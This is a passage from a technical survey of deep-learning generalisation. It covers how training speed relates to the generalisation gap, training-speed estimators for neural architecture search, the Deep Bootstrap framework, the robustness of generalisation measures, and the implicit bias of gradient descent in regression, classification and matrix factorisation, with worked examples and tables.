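| Dropout | −0.861 | −0.069 | 0.119 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | −0.255 | −0.014 | 0.427 | 0.762 |
| Depth | 0.440 | 0.114 | 0.141 | 0.824 |
| Optimiser | −0.030 | 0.072 | 0.245 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | −0.628 | −0.046 | 0.432 | 0.741 |
| Width | 0.043 | −0.021 | 0.230 | 0.269 |
| **Ψ** | −0.279 | −0.016 | 0.292 | 0.516 |
| **τ, all pairs** | −0.264 | −0.088 | 0.311 | 0.484 |

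Networks that took more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. When two networks differed in one hyperparameter, the slower one had the smaller gap in about 64 per cent of pairs (Ψ = −0.279). The number of steps from 0.1 to 0.01 had almost no relation to the gap. Jiang and colleagues took this to suggest that difficulty early in optimisation benefits generalisation.

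In the individual rows, dropout, weight decay and small batches all tended to reduce the gap, and networks that used them also needed more steps. Because these hyperparameters seem to affect both speed and the gap, the correlation between the two does not show that slowness itself helps. For batch size, part of the effect comes from measuring speed in steps. An epoch of 50,000 images is about 1,560 steps with batches of 32 and about 390 with batches of 128, so a network with small batches can take more steps while seeing fewer images.

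Depth had the opposite effect. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in about 95 per cent of the controlled pairs and faster networks in 72 per cent, so the deeper network must have been the faster one in at least two-thirds of the pairs. Both effects were even stronger on SVHN, at 0.956 for depth and −0.912 for dropout. They largely cancelled out when Jiang and colleagues compared all pairs, giving a τ of about zero, although Ψ was still −0.252.

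The learning-rate row shows that two meanings of "fast", a larger learning rate and fewer training steps, do not always coincide in real networks. The larger learning rate gave the smaller gap in about 87 per cent of pairs, while the network that took more steps had the smaller gap in 63 per cent. Both figures can hold only if the larger learning rate needed more steps in at least about half of the pairs. The learning rates in this experiment were already high enough that raising them did not reliably shorten training.

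The kernel argument of Arora and colleagues suggests that networks generalise better when their weights end up close to where they started. But among the networks trained by Jiang and colleagues, those whose weights ended up further away tended to have smaller generalisation gaps (Ψ = −0.341). The correlation was also negative among networks trained without weight decay. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns much wider networks, but it suggests that some other mechanism accounts for the differences in generalisation among these networks.

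Jiang and colleagues also tried to separate causes from coincidences by asking how much information a measure adds about which of two networks has the larger gap, once we know the values of up to two hyperparameters. Scores run from 0 (no information) to 1 (complete information). Steps to loss 0.1 scored 0.013, final gradient noise 0.033 and the best sharpness measure 0.054. Low scores can still be meaningful, since even the true gap scored only 0.050 when random errors of about 5 points were added to it. Training speed therefore carries some information about the gap, but considerably less than sharpness does.

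### Equal loss or equal epochs

Researchers can compare networks after the same number of epochs or at the same training loss, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose a fast network fits its training set in 20 epochs and a slow one needs 60, with the following errors:

| | Fast network | Slow network |
|---|---|---|
| Training error after 20 epochs | 0% | 12% |
| Test error after 20 epochs | 10% | 16% |
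| Generalisation gap after 20 epochs | 10 points | 4 points |
| Test error once training error is zero | 10% | 8% |

After 20 epochs the fast network has the lower test error but the larger generalisation gap. Once both networks have fitted the training data, the slow one has lower test error and a smaller gap. The same two runs can therefore support opposite conclusions about speed, depending on which comparison is reported.

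Jiang and colleagues compared networks at equal training loss because, when they stopped after a fixed number of steps or epochs, the faster networks had fitted the training data more closely and training loss alone could predict generalisation very well, as it did in the ten-epoch vision experiments of the first section. This effect is hard to remove completely. They estimated the loss from 100 random mini-batches, so the networks did not stop at exactly 0.01, and even these small differences in loss had a τ of 0.149 with the generalisation gap. Their finding about early speed also held when they stopped at a loss of 0.1, where Ψ was −0.233.

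Comparing networks at equal loss also has drawbacks. Jiang and colleagues left out data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or flipped images), which engineers use routinely, because most networks trained with it could not reach a loss of 0.01. Stopping at equal loss also gives heavily regularised networks as many steps as they need, whereas an engineer with a fixed budget might have to stop them early. The equal-loss comparison is therefore the better test of which solutions generalise, while comparing at equal epochs is closer to the choice an engineer faces.

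### Predicting which design will do best

The evidence that faster training predicts lower test error is strongest when only the design of the network changes. Neural architecture search automates the search for a good design, often among thousands of candidates. Training every candidate to the end takes a lot of computation, so it helps to predict from the first few epochs which will do best.

Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*, turned the conjecture of Lyle and colleagues into such a predictor. (Lyle is one of the authors.) Their estimator adds up the training losses that a network produces as it learns:

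TSE = Σₜ (average mini-batch training loss during epoch t), for t = 1, …, T

The score is the area under the training loss curve up to epoch T, so a network whose loss falls quickly scores low. One variant gives later epochs more weight, and another counts only the last E epochs.

They tested it on 6,466 designs from a benchmark called NASBench-201, which includes full training records on three image data sets, and on tens of thousands of designs of other kinds. They checked whether the score, computed no later than halfway through training, ranked the designs in the same order as their final test accuracy. The two variants predicted the final ranking better than the usual shortcut of checking each network on a held-out validation set early in training. The variants also did better than summing validation losses in the same way, which is surprising because validation examples, unlike training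 examples, are new to the network.

Ru and colleagues also tried a kind of search that takes less compute, in which the engineer trains one large network and each candidate design inherits some of its weights. They trained every candidate for 100 more mini-batches and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy of the same designs trained from scratch. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly.

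| How the large network was trained | Training-speed estimate | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NASBench-201 designs, RandNAS | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| NASBench-201 designs, FairNAS | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| NASBench-201 designs, MultiPaths | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| DARTS designs, RandNAS | 0.30 | 0.11 |

RandNAS, FairNAS and MultiPaths are different procedures for training the large network, and DARTS is a much larger family of designs. The speed estimate did better in every row, although a correlation of 0.30 leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

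These results are limited evidence about speed for two reasons. First, of the window lengths, counting only the last epoch (E = 1) worked best, and this variant is essentially the current training loss. It measures how far each network has got after the same number of epochs, which Jiang and colleagues took care to hold constant. Unfinished training doesn't fully explain the result, though, because Ru and colleagues were predicting the final accuracy many epochs later. Second, the estimator became less effective once some of the networks began to overfit, and Ru and colleagues recommend stopping the calculation shortly before then or switching to validation accuracy. The estimator is useful mainly while the designs still differ in how well they fit the training data.

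Second, every comparison held the hyperparameters fixed. Ru and colleagues describe the number of steps needed to reach a given loss as a strong predictor of generalisation, but in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues the correlation was modest and had the opposite sign. The depth row of the first table shows how the two studies can be reconciled. Depth is part of the network's design, and in that row faster training did go with a smaller gap. Dropout and weight decay don't change the design and are meant to make the training data harder to fit. Width is also part of the design, but in its row speed had almost no relation to the gap.

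Lyle and colleagues trained a linear model to combine the predictions of several networks. The sum of a network's training losses, which they had linked to its test loss, also predicted the weight that the linear model gave it. They suggest that gradient descent might likewise favour the faster-learning parts of a single network, which would help to explain why it finds solutions that generalise. For linear models, they proved that the largest weight goes to the model with the best score if the models make independent errors, but the parts of one network are unlikely to do so.

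*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) examines whether signals from early in a single run are enough to predict its final accuracy, without comparison to other runs. It covers image classification with short training schedules and leaves changes of optimiser and learning-rate schedule, for which the evidence is weakest, to future work.

### When early speed favours the wrong model

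A model that learns quickly at first can be overtaken later. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, found this among six standard image networks trained on CIFAR-10 training sets of different sizes. DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet trained faster than ResNet-18 and VGG19, meaning they needed fewer examples, but ranked below them when there was more data. Because the comparison used this definition of speed, which comes from the marginal-likelihood argument, and Bayesian averages over many settings of the weights, it does not show that networks needing fewer gradient steps do worse.

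A small example from the same paper shows how this happens. Lotfi and colleagues generated noisy data from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then fitted one model with nine frequencies and another with three. The larger model predicted new points better after about 50 examples, but its vague prior allowed wild curves, so its first few predictions were very poor. With 100 examples its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model, and the smaller model's score stayed higher until there were 297 examples. Between about 50 and 297 examples, choosing by the area under the curve therefore selects the model with worse predictions.

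Lotfi and colleagues propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early terms and counts only the predictions made after the model has seen some of the data. With a cut-off at 85 examples, it was 28.9 for the nine-frequency model and 11.45 for the other. Among the six image networks, the ordinary marginal likelihood correlated positively with test performance on small training sets and negatively on larger ones, while the conditional version correlated positively throughout.

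Changing the nine-frequency model's prior so that high frequencies started with small coefficients removed its early disadvantage and left its final fit almost unchanged. Its early learning speed depended on the prior, which had little effect on predictions after 50 examples. Lyle and colleagues had claimed that models that train faster have a higher marginal likelihood, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that this is true only if the models make equally good predictions before training on any data.

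### Fresh examples at every step

These disagreements all arise because training reuses the same examples. If every mini-batch contained new examples, the loss on each one, computed before the update, would be an unbiased estimate of the test loss, so the training and test curves would coincide. A network whose training loss fell faster than another's would then, by definition, have a test loss that fell faster too.

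Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, used this idea to split the test error in a new way. They compared ordinary training, which they call the Real World, with an Ideal World that has the same network, optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule but fresh examples at every step. After t steps,

test error (Real) = test error (Ideal) + bootstrap error

Dividing test error into training error and generalisation gap is no help under interpolation, because the gap is then the whole test error. In the new division, the Ideal World term depends only on how quickly the network learns from fresh data. The bootstrap error is the extra test error from reusing examples, and it can be small even when the generalisation gap is large. The name comes from the bootstrap in statistics, which treats a sample as if it were the whole population.

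The comparison stops when the Real World network reaches 1 per cent training error. That network barely changes afterwards, while the Ideal World network would keep improving.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured soft error, which is 1 minus the probability the network gives the correct label, because two networks with the same soft error can have different ordinary error. Suppose 80 per cent of ambiguous images of a certain kind are labelled "cat" and 20 per cent "dog". With unlimited fresh data, a network learns to give "cat" a probability of 80 per cent. Its top answer is always "cat", so its ordinary error is 20 per cent. A network that has memorised individual labels answers "cat" for about 80 per cent of new images and "dog" for the rest, so it is wrong 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of the time. The soft error is 32 per cent for both, since the first network gives the correct label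 an average probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

An Ideal World version of 100 epochs on 50,000 images needs 5 million distinct images, far more than CIFAR-10 contains. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore generated 6 million similar images with a diffusion model and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5 per cent accurate. The resulting data set, CIFAR-5m, is close to the original. A network trained on 50,000 of its images reached 91.2 per cent accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test set.

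"The Deep Bootstrap Framework" trained standard networks at three learning rates, from 0.001 to 0.1. At the end of training, soft errors in the Real World and the Ideal World were very close, although the Ideal World networks had seen a hundred times as many different images. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional designs, with between 70,000 and 5.5 million weights, the difference was often within 3 per cent. A second test used real photographs of hunting dogs and birds, but it only approximated the Ideal World because the networks saw the same 155,000 images up to eight times.

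A difference of 3 per cent is small compared with the range of errors across 500 designs, but it is too large to show which of two good networks is better when they differ by one point. The bootstrap error was also larger with small training sets and without data augmentation, and it can be large in simple linear regression. The test loss, unlike the soft error, differed drastically between the two worlds. Nakkiran and colleagues put this down to the Real World networks' weights, which grow without limit and make the networks overconfident.

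When the bootstrap error is small, the final test error is roughly the Ideal World error at the step where ordinary training stops. Learning faster from fresh examples therefore lowers the test error, but fitting the fixed training set faster ends training sooner and leaves less time to improve. Suppose the Ideal World error is 20 per cent after 10,000 steps and 12 per cent after 30,000. A network that fits its training set in 10,000 steps ends with a test error of about 20 per cent. A regulariser that delays the fit to 30,000 steps, without slowing learning from fresh data, lowers this to about 12 per cent.

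Nakkiran and colleagues observed this pattern with data augmentation. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, augmentation had little effect on the Ideal World curve but delayed when the network fitted its training set. Larger training sets helped mainly by causing the same delay. Dropout could also delay fitting, which could explain the negative correlations that Jiang and colleagues found. However, they trained their networks without data augmentation, and the bootstrap error tends to be larger in that setting.

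Network design mostly affects generalisation through how fast a network learns from fresh data. In The Deep Bootstrap, Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that can represent every function the convolutional network can. Both fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network generalised much better and learned much faster from fresh data. The usual explanation is that its implicit bias leads it to a better interpolating solution. Nakkiran and colleagues instead treat the difference as a question about optimisation, asking why some networks learn faster from fresh data, but they do not answer it.

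In the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, networks fit a training set with random labels about as fast as one with true labels. The two cases differ completely in how fast networks learn from new examples, because a network given fresh random labels at every step never does better than guessing.

Nakkiran and colleagues noted that two large language models, GPT-3 and T5, had trained on so much text that they could not fit all of it. The memorisation figures from Morris and colleagues in the first section suggest the same of later models. When a model sees most of its text about once, it trains mostly on fresh examples, so at a given number of steps, the design or optimiser with the lower training loss should also have the lower loss on new text of the same kind. Choosing by training speed is then sound.

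The argument applies to new text from the same source, but not to passages that occur many times in the training data, which a model can memorise, or to tasks unlike the training text. It applies less well to fine-tuning, which often involves several passes over a small set of examples. Nakkiran and colleagues took an image model from an early and a late stage of its original training and fine-tuned each version on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The later version generalised better and also learned faster in the Ideal World, so speed on fresh data was still a good guide to generalisation.

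This may explain why engineers use the same designs for small and large data sets. ResNet-101, for example, is competitive both on 50,000 images, which it can memorise, and on a billion Instagram images, which are too many for it to memorise. The best design for a billion images is the one that learns fastest, and the best design for 50,000 is the one that generalises best. If the bootstrap error is small, these are usually the same design.

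### How reliable are the measures?

Jiang and colleagues and Ru and colleagues both rely on averages, which can hide failures. The Ψ of −0.279 for early training speed averages values that include −0.861 for dropout and 0.440 for depth. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues for judging a measure by how well it holds up across different settings. By this stricter standard, the lowest entry in each column of the first table matters most. That entry is −0.861 for steps to loss 0.1, 0.119 for final gradient noise and 0.148 for the sharpness measure, so only the last two had the right sign everywhere. The path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output, also had the right sign everywhere, with a lowest value of 0.049 and a Ψ of 0.311.

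Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show that passing such a test isn't enough. They argue that many measures computed from trained networks are fragile, meaning that small changes to training alter them drastically while the network performs about as well as before. Their main example is the path norm of a ResNet-50 trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. With SGD with momentum, a variant that keeps a running total of past gradients, the path norm was about 10⁵ on the smallest training sets and fell steadily as they added data. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 10⁻¹ and followed no steady trend. Cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold barely changed the test error, but it brought the path norm back to between 10⁵ and 10⁶, from where it fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew.

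In the same experiments, SGD with momentum fitted all the training images after about 27 epochs, while Adam took about 114. Their test errors were comparable, so a fourfold difference in training speed had little effect on generalisation in this case. The path norm also kept drifting after the networks had fitted every label, slowly downwards with SGD and upwards with Adam. Zhang and Louis think the likely cause is that the optimisers keep enlarging the network's outputs at different rates.

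Zhang and Louis accept the objection that optimisers lead to different solutions and that a good measure should respond to those differences. They say their complaint applies only where the network's predictions stay essentially the same. Networks with similar test errors may not meet this condition, because they can make equally many mistakes on different images.

They avoid the problem with a cleaner test. Normalisation layers make many networks scale-invariant, so multiplying their weights by a constant leaves the predictions unchanged. For such networks, they prove that a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay has an exact counterpart with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably changing weight decay. The two runs make the same predictions at every step, but the weights in one can become orders of magnitude larger, as can any measure that depends on their size.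 Both runs reach a given loss in the same number of steps despite their different learning rates, so the size of the learning rate alone is a poor indicator of how fast such a network is training.

Zhang and Louis compared measures on a single scale by calculating how much each one varied among runs with nearly identical test error, after subtracting the variation due to random seeds. Path norms were highly unstable, as were standard PAC-Bayes measures, which are based on how much random change the weights tolerate. The number of weights was stable, with a score of about zero, but it is a poor guide to generalisation. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, networks with more weights tended to have smaller generalisation gaps (Ψ = −0.154), the opposite of the classical prediction.

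Some measures are insensitive in a more harmful way. One well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although test errors on these data sets differ widely. Zhang and Louis also examined recent bounds that come close to the actual test error by compressing the network. These bounds consisted mostly of the compressed network's training error, and their complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew.

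The measure that did best in their tests is a bound based on a form of marginal likelihood, the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training set. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the bound, because it depends on functions rather than on particular weights. The bound rose smoothly as they corrupted more of the labels in a two-class version of FashionMNIST. It also ranked the three data sets correctly by difficulty and tracked the fall in error as the amount of data grew.

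The bound is stable, but it leaves out any features that a real network learns during training, because Zhang and Louis estimate the probability with a Gaussian process, the statistical model that a network approaches as its width grows without limit. It also has the same value for every optimiser and learning rate. It can therefore help explain why one design or data set leads to better generalisation than another, but it gives no information about whether a faster optimiser would find a better or worse solution.

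## Which of the many perfect fits does gradient descent choose?

The experiments above compare finished networks, so they do not show how the optimiser reached one perfect fit out of many. Mathematicians have worked this out exactly for a few simple models, at least when the learning rate is small enough for training to follow gradient flow closely. Their proofs also give the training time, so we can check whether the fastest route to a perfect fit leads to one that generalises well.

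### The smallest fit in linear regression

A linear model predicts the label of an input x as w·x, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and y the list of labels. The squared-error loss ½‖Xw − y‖² has the gradient

∇L(w) = Xᵀ(Xw − y)

The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's current error on it. If gradient descent starts from w = 0, every step adds multiples of the training inputs, so w remains a linear combination of them.

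Suppose training ends at a perfect fit w, and let v be any other perfect fit. Both make the same predictions on the training set, so the difference z = v − w satisfies Xz = 0. That makes z perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to w. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖z‖²

so v is longer than w. Gradient descent from zero therefore reaches the perfect fit with the smallest weights, although nothing in the loss favours small weights. Mini-batches and momentum do not change the result, because they too only add multiples of the training inputs. Preconditioning can change it, as Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, point out.

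A single training example shows the difference. Let x = (2, 1) with label 1. The perfect fits are then the points on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. Starting from the origin, plain gradient descent moves in the direction (2, 1), and with η = 0.2 it reaches the line in one step, at (0.4, 0.2). A simple preconditioner divides each component of the gradient by the curvature of its own weight, which is 4 for w₁ and 1 for w₂. This multiplies the gradient by diag(1/4, 1), so the weights move in the direction (0.5, 1). With η = 0.5 they reach the line in one step, at (0.25, 0.5).

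Both methods reached zero loss in one step. The Hessian of this loss is the same everywhere, with eigenvalues 5 and 0, so the two solutions also have the same sharpness and every other measure of curvature. Yet the two models predict 0.2 and 0.5 for the new input (0, 1).

Which prediction is better depends on the data. The preconditioned solution is the smallest fit after rescaling the two features to the same size, as if the input were (1, 1). This rescaling makes sense if the first feature is larger only because someone recorded it in smaller units. If it is larger because it carries more of the signal, the plain solution is likely to be better.

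### Large margins in classification

Most of the networks in the previous sections are classifiers, trained on a loss that never reaches zero. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the logistic loss on an example is ln(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where the score u = y(w·x) is positive if the model classifies the example correctly. If some w classifies the whole training set correctly, doubling w doubles every score and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training. Only the direction of w affects the predicted classes. The margin is the smallest score in the training set divided by ‖w‖, which equals the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example.

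Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of w converges to the one with the largest margin. When the scores are large, the loss on an example is almost exactly e⁻ᵘ, and the gradient is a sum of the training inputs weighted by e⁻ᵘ. If two examples lie at distances 1 and 1.5 from the boundary, then once w has length 10, their scores are 10 and 15, and the nearer example has about 150 times as much weight in the gradient. As w grows, the nearest examples dominate the gradient, and w becomes a positive combination of them alone. The same condition defines the solution of the support vector machine, a classical method designed to maximise the margin.

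The starting point and the learning rate do not affect this limit, as long as the learning rate is small enough for training to converge. But convergence is very slow. With one weight and one example x = 1, gradient flow on the loss e⁻ʷ gives dw/dt = e⁻ʷ, so w grows as ln t and the loss falls as 1/t. In general, the weights grow as ln t in the direction of the largest margin, plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost every data set. The error in the direction therefore shrinks only as 1/ln t.

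In an example with two weights, the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 2), both in the positive class, and the loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂). Gradient flow from zero gives w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t). The margin is largest when w₂ is half of w₁.

| Time t | Training loss | w₂ / w₁ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0124 | 0.649 | 0.839 |
| 10⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.575 | 0.867 |
| 10⁸ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.538 | 0.881 |
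| Limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.894 |

Between t = 100 and t = 10⁸ the loss falls a millionfold, while the gap between the margin and its limit shrinks only fourfold. Most of the margin's growth happens early, but the rest comes only once the training loss is negligible.

Soudry and colleagues saw something similar in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, and the error on held-back images fell from 9.1 to 8.9 per cent. The loss on the held-back images rose from 0.77 to 1.18 because the network grew more overconfident, as Nakkiran and colleagues described. Choosing the network with the lowest held-back loss in their table, at epoch 50, would have given an error of 12.4 per cent. The experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't test it closely, because the late improvement in error is small and the network still misclassified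 a few training images at epoch 400.

Their theorem covers linear classifiers and some networks in which only one layer is still changing. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended it to homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input). In these networks, which Ma and colleagues also studied, rescaling the weights only rescales the output. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the margin never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin. In a linear classifier, only the largest-margin solution satisfies those conditions, but a deep network can have many points that satisfy them, some with much smaller margins than others.

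Since the margin keeps growing as the loss falls, a method that lowers the loss faster should also enlarge the margin faster. Lyu and Li tested this on MNIST with a learning rate that grows as the loss shrinks. After 10,000 epochs the margin was about 1.2 × 10⁻³, compared with 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ at a constant learning rate. Training for longer also made the networks more robust, meaning that it took a larger change to an image to alter the predicted class, for both training and test images. For linear classifiers, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) examines variable step sizes as a way to reach the largest margin sooner.

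Under gradient flow, changing the learning rate over time changes how fast the weights move along their path but not the path itself, so speeding up training this way involves no trade-off in the theory. A preconditioner does change the path. When Soudry and colleagues trained a linear classifier with Adam for two million epochs, it did not converge to the direction with the largest margin.

### Filling in a matrix

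The models so far have no hidden layer. The simplest model with one is matrix factorisation, which researchers usually study on the problem of filling in a table. Suppose a table records how 100 people rate 100 films, with many ratings missing. The known ratings are the training data and the missing ones are the test data. If everyone's ratings depend on a few underlying tastes, the table has low rank, meaning every row is a combination of a few basic rows. The table's singular values measure the strengths of these components, and its nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values.

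If every entry were a separate weight, gradient descent would fit the known ratings and leave the missing ones where they started. Writing the table as a product W = W₂W₁ of two full-size matrices and training both factors gives a two-layer network without ReLU units. This network can still represent any table, but the factorisation changes where gradient descent ends up. Gunasekar and colleagues generated 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2 and gave the model 300 linear measurements of each. Gradient descent on the factors, with small steps from a start near zero, recovered the hidden matrix well, whereas gradient descent on the matrix itself fitted the measurements but did not recover it.

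They conjectured that gradient descent on the factors converges to the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm as the step size and starting point approach zero. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If all the matrices are diagonal, the nuclear norm becomes the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimising the ℓ1 norm tends to give sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero.

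The conjecture is wrong in general. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) filled in 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, using products of two, three and four matrices. With many known entries, every version recovered the hidden matrix, which was also the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. With few known entries, gradient descent reached matrices with a larger nuclear norm than the smallest-norm fit but a lower effective rank (a measure that ignores very weak components). Deeper products had lower effective rank and filled in the missing entries more accurately.

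They traced the effect of depth to the speed at which components grow. In a product of N matrices, the gradient drives each singular value σ at a rate proportional to

σ^(2 − 2/N)

With a single matrix the exponent is zero, so large and small components move equally fast. If one component is 100 times weaker than another and the gradient is equally strong for both, the weaker one moves 100 times more slowly when N = 2 and about 460 times more slowly when N = 3. Because strong components grow faster, training can reach a perfect fit before the weak ones have grown much.

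Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, showed that replacing the nuclear norm with some other norm cannot rescue the conjecture. They used a 2 × 2 matrix with one unknown entry:

- top left: unknown
- top right: 1
- bottom left: 1
- bottom right: 0

Minimising any norm would keep the unknown entry bounded, and minimising any common norm would set it to 0. Yet with a probability of at least one half over the random start, gradient flow drives it towards infinity. This happens when the determinant, the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, starts positive. The determinant cannot change sign during training, because no singular value of the product matrix reaches zero in a finite time. It therefore stays positive while the off-diagonal entries approach 1, so the product of the diagonal entries must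 stay above roughly 1. By the time the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, the unknown entry must be about 100 or more.

The singular values are then about 100 and 0.01, so the matrix is very close to rank 1. If the unknown entry were 0, both singular values would be 1. Razin and Cohen conclude that a preference for low rank describes gradient descent on these models better than a preference for a small value of any norm. The preference for low rank helps only if the hidden matrix has low rank. If the true entry were 0, the prediction would get worse as the training loss fell.

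Norms still describe some other effects of training well. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, look for the penalty whose gradient would cancel the loss gradient that remains at the end of training. For linear regression, the method recovered the penalty on squared weights that theory predicts for early stopping. It also found an effect of this kind for dropout in deep networks. The user has to choose the family of candidate penalties in advance, so the method would detect a preference for low rank only if one of the candidates could express it.

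### One component at a time

The growth rates also determine the order in which a factorised model learns. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, work through a case where the model sees every entry of a symmetric matrix and each component starts at a tiny strength α. A component whose final strength is s follows

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

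Because the growth is proportional to σ, almost nothing happens at first. The component then grows exponentially at a rate of 2s and levels off at s. It reaches half its final strength at

t = ln(s/α − 1) / (2s)

The wait is therefore roughly proportional to 1/s, with a factor that depends on the logarithm of the starting strength. The table gives the waiting times for three components of the real pattern and a weak one that represents noise.

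| Final strength s | Wait from α = 10⁻⁶ | Wait from α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.05 (noise) | 108 | 13.9 |

Between the appearance of one component and the next, the loss barely changes because the weights are close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Each new component appears as the weights escape one saddle, after which they move towards the next.

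The slower start separates the pattern from the noise more cleanly. From α = 10⁻⁶, the noise takes about eight times as long to learn as the weakest real component. From α = 0.01, it takes less than four times as long and starts at a fifth of its final strength. Training from a small α and stopping at t = 20 recovers the three real components and almost none of the noise. If training continues indefinitely, the model learns the noise too, because the training data include every entry, which leaves only one perfect fit.

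When entries are missing, the order in which the model learns components can decide which perfect fit it reaches, because training ends once the components learned so far fit the known entries. Li and colleagues give evidence that gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialisation is then equivalent to a greedy procedure that starts with the best rank-1 fit and adds another component only when the current rank is not enough to fit the data. They used this to construct a 4 × 4 counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture, in which the greedy procedure ends at a matrix other than the one with the smallest nuclear norm.

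The waits are longer in deeper networks. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) derives waiting times for products of any number of matrices. As a component's starting strength shrinks, its wait grows logarithmically with two matrices and as a power law with three or more. A component of strength 1 that starts at 10⁻⁶ waits about 7 units of time with two matrices and about 99 with three. Some newer optimisers, such as Muon, remove most of the waiting by making all components grow at a similar speed.

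### Large and small starting weights

The size of the starting weights matters just as much without any matrices. Take a model with one weight whose prediction is w², and suppose the correct prediction is 1. With the loss (w² − 1)²/2, gradient flow gives

dw/dt = 2w(1 − w²)

If w starts at a small value α, it grows as αe²ᵗ while small and approaches 1 after a time of about ½ ln(1/α). This time increases as α gets smaller, from 1.15 for α = 0.1 to 4.6 for α = 0.0001.

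Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a version with many features, in which each feature i has the coefficient

βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ²

The model is still linear in its input, but gradient descent adjusts p and q instead of β. All the weights start at α, so every coefficient starts at zero. Woodworth and colleagues found the exact quantity that the final fit minimises. For large α, this quantity behaves like the ℓ2 norm (the ordinary length of β), as in plain regression, and as α approaches zero it behaves like the ℓ1 norm.

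When α is large, each weight needs to change by only a small fraction of its value, so training is in the lazy regime and the smallest-norm argument applies. When α is small, training is in the rich regime, where the weights must grow many times over and the coefficients with the strongest pull grow exponentially faster than the rest.

The example x = (2, 1) with label 1 shows both regimes. The perfect fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (0.4, 0.2), and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0.5, 0), which does not use the second feature. The table gives the solution that gradient flow reaches on the loss ½(2β₁ + β₂ − 1)² and the time the prediction takes to reach 0.99.

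| Starting size α | Solution (β₁, β₂) | Time to fit | Sharpness at the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.400, 0.199) | 0.11 | 40.7 |
| 0.1 | (0.467, 0.067) | 1.07 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | (0.496, 0.007) | 1.64 | 8.0 |

The slower runs reach sparser solutions. Part of the difference in time comes from sharpness, because the run from α = 1 has a sharper loss and would need a smaller learning rate. But even if each run used a learning rate inversely proportional to its final sharpness, the run from α = 0.01 would need nearly three times as many steps as the run from α = 1.

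Whether sparser is better again depends on the data. Woodworth and colleagues considered regression with d features of which only r matter. To generalise well, the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm needs a number of examples proportional to r ln d, while the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm needs a number proportional to d. With 5 relevant features out of 1,000, r ln d is about 35 and d is 1,000. In such problems the large start fits the training data quickly and perfectly but is nearly useless on new examples.

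They describe this as a tension between generalisation and optimisation, since a smaller α can improve generalisation but makes it harder to escape the region around zero. In this model, α may have to be exponentially small for the fit to come close to the smallest ℓ1 norm. With cubes or higher powers in place of squares, α can be much larger. A slightly larger training set also allows a much larger α.

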